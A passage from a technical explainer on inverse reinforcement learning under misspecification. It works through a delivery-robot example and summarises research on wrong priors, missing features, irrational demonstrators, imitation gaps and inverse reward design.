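| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all of them | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| A single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When all the environments were about equally distinct, using more than one made the biggest difference, and choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice mattered more when some were nearly redundant. The version without the warm-up did best in both columns, although the theoretical guarantee covers only the version with the warm-up.

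The experts were simulated, and the learner knew how consistent they were, which affected some of its choices. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal, because the simulated expert then wandered at random, and this showed that the remaining cells were equally good. A person would probably stop or complain instead.

Villin and colleagues also prove that if the new environment depends on something that none of the available environments reveal, an error remains that more demonstrations can't reduce. If none of the company's sites has stairs, for example, the engineer has to build a test site, ask people to judge planned paths, or keep relying on the manager's figure.

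## What happens when the expert's knowledge is wrong

Demonstrations can correct some of an expert's mistakes but not others. The table shows four mistakes about the delivery robot's costs, and the weight the robot learns as it sees more choices at the old site. The ratio of choices stays at nine trips on the pavement to one across the grass.

| Mistake | True weight | 10 choices | 100 choices | 1,000 choices |
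|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager expects a grass weight of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.11 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| The engineer centres the prior on the stair weight on 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A rule says that the grass weight is at least 2 | 1.55 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The feature list omits slope, and all the grass slopes | 0.5 (grass) | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

The demonstrations soon outweigh the manager's belief about grass. The mistake about stairs persists because nobody demonstrates near stairs, just as false obstacles far from a driven path could remain in the Milton Keynes maps. A few walks at a site with stairs could still correct this mistake. No evidence can correct the false rule, because it gives every grass weight below 2 a prior probability of zero, so the posterior probability is also zero whatever the likelihood.

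The false rule also makes the robot overconfident. If the prior is flat above 2, then after 1,000 choices nearly all of the posterior lies just above 2, with a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.026 without the rule. The problem can be detected by comparing the robot's predictions with what people do. At a weight of 2, the robot predicts that people will cross the grass on 1.8% of trips, but they cross it on 10%.

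### A missing feature

The error in the last row of the table is harder to notice, because the robot's predictions at the old site are perfect. People there dislike both grass (true weight 0.5) and slopes (1.05). Every grass cell slopes, so the shortcut's true cost is 6 + 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1.05 = 12.2, and people take the pavement 90% of the time. The robot has no slope feature, so it attributes the whole effect to grass and learns w_G = 1.55.

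At another site, the shortcut has the same length and the same four grass cells, but the ground is flat. Its true cost is 8, less than the pavement's 10. The robot still gives it a cost of 12.2 and takes the pavement, which adds 2 to the true cost of each trip. The robot also underestimates the cost of sloping pavement. A shortcut of length 6 with six sloping paved cells has a true cost of 12.3, but the robot gives it a cost of 6 and takes it.

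Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. With a single fork, the learned grass weight is the true weight plus the slope weight times the number of sloping cells per grass cell. If only two of the four grass cells sloped, the robot would learn a grass weight of 0.5 + 1.05 × 0.5, or about 1.03.

More data from the old site narrows the posterior around the wrong weight, so comparing its spread with the prior's doesn't reveal the error. The data can even pull the estimate away from an expert's correct prior. Suppose the manager correctly expects a grass weight of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 choices, the MAP estimate is 1.52, and an engineer who noticed the disagreement would probably blame the manager.

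Demonstrations on flat grass would reveal the problem. People there take the shortcut 88% of the time, while the robot predicts 10%. Retraining on equal numbers of trips from both sites wouldn't fix this, because the two forks look identical to the robot. The robot would learn a weight of about 1.01 and predict a nearly even split at both. When a model fits each site separately but can't fit them together, the engineer should look for a missing feature. Adding slope to the list and training on both sites gives the right weights. With data from the old site alone, the split between the grass and slope weights would stay uncertain, as it did for grass and sun, but the robot's posterior would at least show that uncertainty.

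### Separating what people want from how they err

An engineer can also be wrong about the demonstrator. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that engineers can't avoid this problem by learning the behaviour model and the reward together and preferring the simplest combination that explains what people do.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the learner already knows π in every state, so further demonstrations can't help.

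Any reward can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. The learner therefore needs a reason to prefer some pairs to others. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Three absurd explanations do very well by this measure:

- The person wants nothing and follows π regardless. The reward is zero everywhere.
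- The person wants only to do what they are already doing. The reward is 1 for the action in π and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to do anything else. The reward is −1 for the action in π and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short piece of code can compute π from any planner and reward that together explain it, so no explanation can be much simpler than π itself. A short piece of code can also build each absurd pair from π, which makes these pairs about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of a person is more complex because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd pairs.

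Armstrong and Mindermann present the third step as a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may give different answers at different times. Any account of someone's biases therefore seems to contain information that isn't in π.

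Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward in a realistic pair, and having the planner reverse it back before planning, gives a new pair that predicts the same behaviour and needs only slightly more code. In the robot example, the model still predicts that people take the pavement 90% of the time if the sign of every cost is reversed and β is set to −1. According to this explanation, people love long walks and grass but tend to choose what they like least. A robot that served this preference would look for the longest and grassiest route. The softmax learner avoids this conclusion only because the engineer assumed that β is positive.

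Armstrong and Mindermann answer several objections:

- Program length depends on the programming language, and in a specially designed language the realistic pair could be the shortest. They accept this, and limit the claim to languages that can express simple operations, such as changing a sign, in short programs.
- A measure of complexity could include running time. This doesn't exclude the person who wants nothing, because that pair takes about as long to run as π.
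- The learner could limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward. This fails because each absurd pair has one very simple part.
- The learner could require the planner and reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three pairs above, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.
- Many biases might be sensible uses of limited thinking time, which would give the learner a prior over planners. They reply that working this out seems extremely difficult, and that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

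They are more hopeful about looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want money and believe she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter her opponent and believe he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps in her reasoning differ. An observer who knew what each step represented could use them to tell the two cases apart.

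People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. An expert's statement that grass is never a benefit is one such assumption, and it excludes the sign-reversed explanation of the robot's data. It doesn't exclude the explanation that the demonstrator takes the pavement purely out of habit. The argument therefore supports using expert knowledge, but it also means that behaviour alone can't confirm that knowledge.

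### Which wrong behaviour models do little harm

In practice, engineers choose a behaviour model and hope it's close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors each common model tolerates when the learner has unlimited data from one environment. Their weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

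| Model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Action softmax | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

Errors in the softmax model therefore do fairly little harm in the environment where people gave the demonstrations, but they can lead to wrong choices elsewhere. Suppose the true grass weight is 1.1 and people take the worse route one time in ten, however small the difference in cost. At the old site, the true costs are 10 for the pavement and 10.4 for the shortcut. The softmax learner again infers a weight of 1.55, which correctly favours the pavement. At the site with a shortcut of length 4 and four grass cells, the shortcut's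 true cost is 8.4, but the robot estimates 10.2 and wrongly takes the pavement.

Assuming β = 1 instead of 3 moved the robot's grass weight from 1.18 to 1.55 and changed its route at a new site, although a wrong β seems harmless in the table. The error changed the route because the engineer had fixed the length weight at 1, which is a form of prior knowledge. If the learner could also adjust the length weight, and people chose at forks where the paths differed in length, assuming β = 1 when the true value is 3 would make every learned weight three times too large, which wouldn't change any route.

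None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. But the 2022 analysis requires exactly the same optimal policies, so it left open whether a small error would do only a little damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the damage as a distance between two rewards. They remove the parts of each reward that can't affect behaviour, such as shaping, rescale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. This gives a number from 0, when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

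Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can provably produce a distance of about 0.5 between the learned and true rewards, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Potential shaping explains how this can happen. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99, but the true one is 0.98. Giving a state a potential of 1,000 adds 990 to the reward for entering it and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. These amounts cancel at a discount factor of 0.99, so the change doesn't affect how well the learned reward fits the demonstrations. A planner that uses the true discount factor reduces the later loss to 980, so each visit earns an unintended bonus of 10. The same theorem holds for errors in the transition probabilities.

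These results describe the worst reward that fits, but a learner need not choose it. Prior knowledge can make that outcome less likely. If the engineer's prior ruled out potentials above 10, the bonus in this example would be at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may help, but warn that the true reward must remain in the restricted set. They make a related point in their 2022 paper. If there is a 95% probability that the true reward is sparse, and the learner returns a sparse reward whenever one fits, then any tolerance proved for sparse rewards applies with at least 95% probability.

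The 2024 paper also proves that under any continuous behaviour model, including the softmax, a tiny change in the observed policy can nearly reverse the learned reward. At the robot's fork, a pavement share of 51% gives a grass weight of 1.01, while 49% gives 0.99, which reverses the order of the two routes. The distance between these two rewards is 1 because the measure ignores their size, but choosing the wrong route would lower the robot's reward by only 0.04. Small changes can matter more for rare actions, as when a fall in the grass share from 1% to 0.01% raises the learned weight from 2.15 to 3.30.

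### Limiting the mistakes instead of modelling them

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid assuming how people make mistakes. The engineer states only how large each demonstrator's loss could be. A reward r is feasible if every demonstrator k satisfies

(best achievable value under r) − (value of demonstrator k's behaviour under r) ≤ ε_k,

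where ε_k is the stated limit. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can approach the right one even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as different demonstrators reveal different parts of the task.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten a trip. In one version, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. The error measures how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the new method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum-entropy learner's error barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

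In another test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to judge sequences of tool calls. With the new method and all five demonstrators, it scored the correct sequence above a nearly correct one 75.2% of the time. A maximum-entropy learner did so 32.3% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. In both tests the demonstrators made systematic mistakes, which a model that assumes random errors handles badly. The new method also used extra information. Among the feasible rewards, it favoured those that most separated the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse.

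The guarantees hold only if the limits don't exclude the true reward. A limit that is too low excludes it, as a false hard rule would. At the robot's original fork, people lose 0.22 units per trip on average if the true grass weight is 1.55. A limit of 0.5 allows any weight between 0.86 and 2.25, which includes the true one, but a limit of 0.1 allows only weights between 0.97 and 1.25, which excludes it. At the site with a shortcut of length 4 and four grass cells, the robot would cross the grass under any weight in that narrower range, although the pavement is slightly better. More trips in the same proportions wouldn't change the range. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

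### When the demonstrator knows more than the robot

A demonstrator may also use information that the robot doesn't have. A person picking fruit can feel whether it is ripe, while a robot with only a camera may need to look at it from several sides. The demonstrations don't show this step because a person doesn't need it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to learn from such demonstrations.

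Hidden information can distort the learned reward in the same way as a missing feature. In one experiment, the expert preferred a free route, but it was unavailable 90% of the time, so the expert usually had to take a route that cost 1. A learner that didn't account for this misjudged the expert's preference and performed worse. When the learner inferred whether the free route was available in each demonstration, it performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

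The robot may know the right reward for everything the expert did but not the reward for exploring. Vuorio and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two doors. Behind one is gold, with a reward of 10, and behind the other is a tiger, with a reward of −100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1. The expert knows where the gold is, so it always opens the right door and never listens. An agent that only copies how often the expert opens each door chooses at random and gets −45 on average, ignoring discounting. With perfect hearing, it could listen once, open the right door and get a total of 9.

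The expert's behaviour gives no information about the cost of listening, so the engineer has to specify it. The method first learns a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations. It then sets the reward for a list of exploratory states or actions to k times the highest possible reward. The engineer chooses k or gives a prior over it. The method then finds the policy with the highest expected reward, given the agent's uncertainty about where the tiger is. In the door example, the correct value of k is −0.1.

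Vuorio and colleagues varied the average value of k. As it approached 1, the agent listened more and found the gold more often, but at exactly 1 it never opened a door. In a larger maze with image inputs, the agent explored about as much as one with a hand-written reward when k was in a middle range, and too much or too little outside that range.

We can calculate how much an error would hurt performance in the door example. Suppose each listen gives the right answer 85% of the time and there is no discounting. The best strategy is to keep listening until one door leads by a certain number of answers. A higher stated cost of listening makes the agent settle for a smaller lead.

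| Stated cost of listening | Lead needed to open a door | Average number of listens | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average reward at the true cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 5.7 | 0.1% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.5% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.0 | 15% | −7.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | −45 |

If the expert states a listening cost that is ten times too low or three times too high, the agent loses only about 1 unit of reward. Much larger overestimates are dangerous because the agent starts guessing which door to open. If the stated cost is zero, another listen always seems worthwhile, so the agent never opens a door.

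Further demonstrations can't correct the stated cost, because the expert has no reason to listen and the agent observes no rewards while acting. The engineer must also decide which states are safe to explore. If the list for a delivery robot included stairs, the robot would treat them as a way to gather information with little penalty.

### Treating a hand-written cost as evidence

Engineers make similar mistakes when they write a whole cost function by hand. A stair weight of zero may mean that stairs are harmless, or that the engineer never thought about them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and take into account the situations the designer had in mind.

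They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment M. Let v be the written weights, w the true weights, and φ(v, M) the average features of the robot's behaviour when it optimises v in M. The probability of writing v is

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w · φ(v, M)),

where β sets how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ(v, M)) / Z(w).

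Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ(v′, M)) over all weights v′ that the designer could have written. This prevents the posterior from favouring rewards that make every possible behaviour look good. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require planning with every possible v′, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by using a sample of weights or by running ordinary maximum-entropy IRL as though the designer had given β demonstrations of the robot's behaviour under v.

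Suppose an engineer considered only the original fork and gave the delivery robot a grass weight of 3 and a stair weight of 0. A robot that uses these weights as written will go down any stairs that shorten its trip. Every stair weight would have led to the same behaviour at the original fork, so under inverse reward design the zero is no evidence about stairs, and the posterior on w_S equals the prior. The 3 is only weak evidence about grass. If the robot always takes the lowest-cost route, weights of 2, 3 and 10 all keep it on the pavement, so they support the same conclusion.

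A planner that uses only the posterior mean would ignore the uncertainty about stairs, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample several sets of weights and choose the path whose highest cost across the samples is lowest. If one sample had a stair weight of 8, the shortcut would cost 28 in that sample, and the robot would stay on the pavement.

Inverse Reward Design tested its method on simulated grids called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for reaching a target while preferring dirt to grass, and the training grid contained no lava. Lava covered 5% of the test grid. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the designer had no reason to give it a meaningful weight. In another, two sensors gave matching readings during training but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the target. The hardest versions had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements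 whose values depended on the terrain.

The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It avoided lava reliably in the simple versions, and did about as well when the written reward was a weighted sum of the raw measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The designers were simulated, so the experiments don't test whether real engineers make the kinds of errors the model assumes.

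The worst-case planner also needs a reference point. A route whose features are all zero has zero reward under every set of weights, so the planner chooses it unless another route has a positive reward under all of them. But engineers often choose the zero point of a feature arbitrarily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and found that the average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best. A robot with this reference point tends to fall back on familiar behaviour when it is unsure.

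This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. The method uses linear rewards and assumes that the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot can measure slope but its engineer ignored it, the posterior can include rewards that penalise slope. If the robot can't measure slope, the posterior can't include the right reward, and the robot will make the same mistake on flat grass as before.

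Later work collects more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines these rewards as independent evidence about a single true reward. An engineer who overlooked the same hazard in every environment would violate the independence assumption, and the robot would become too confident. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the robot proposes new environments to the designer, chosen to reduce expected loss in deployment. If the delivery robot proposed a site with stairs, the engineer would have a reason to add a weight for stairs before the robot reached any.
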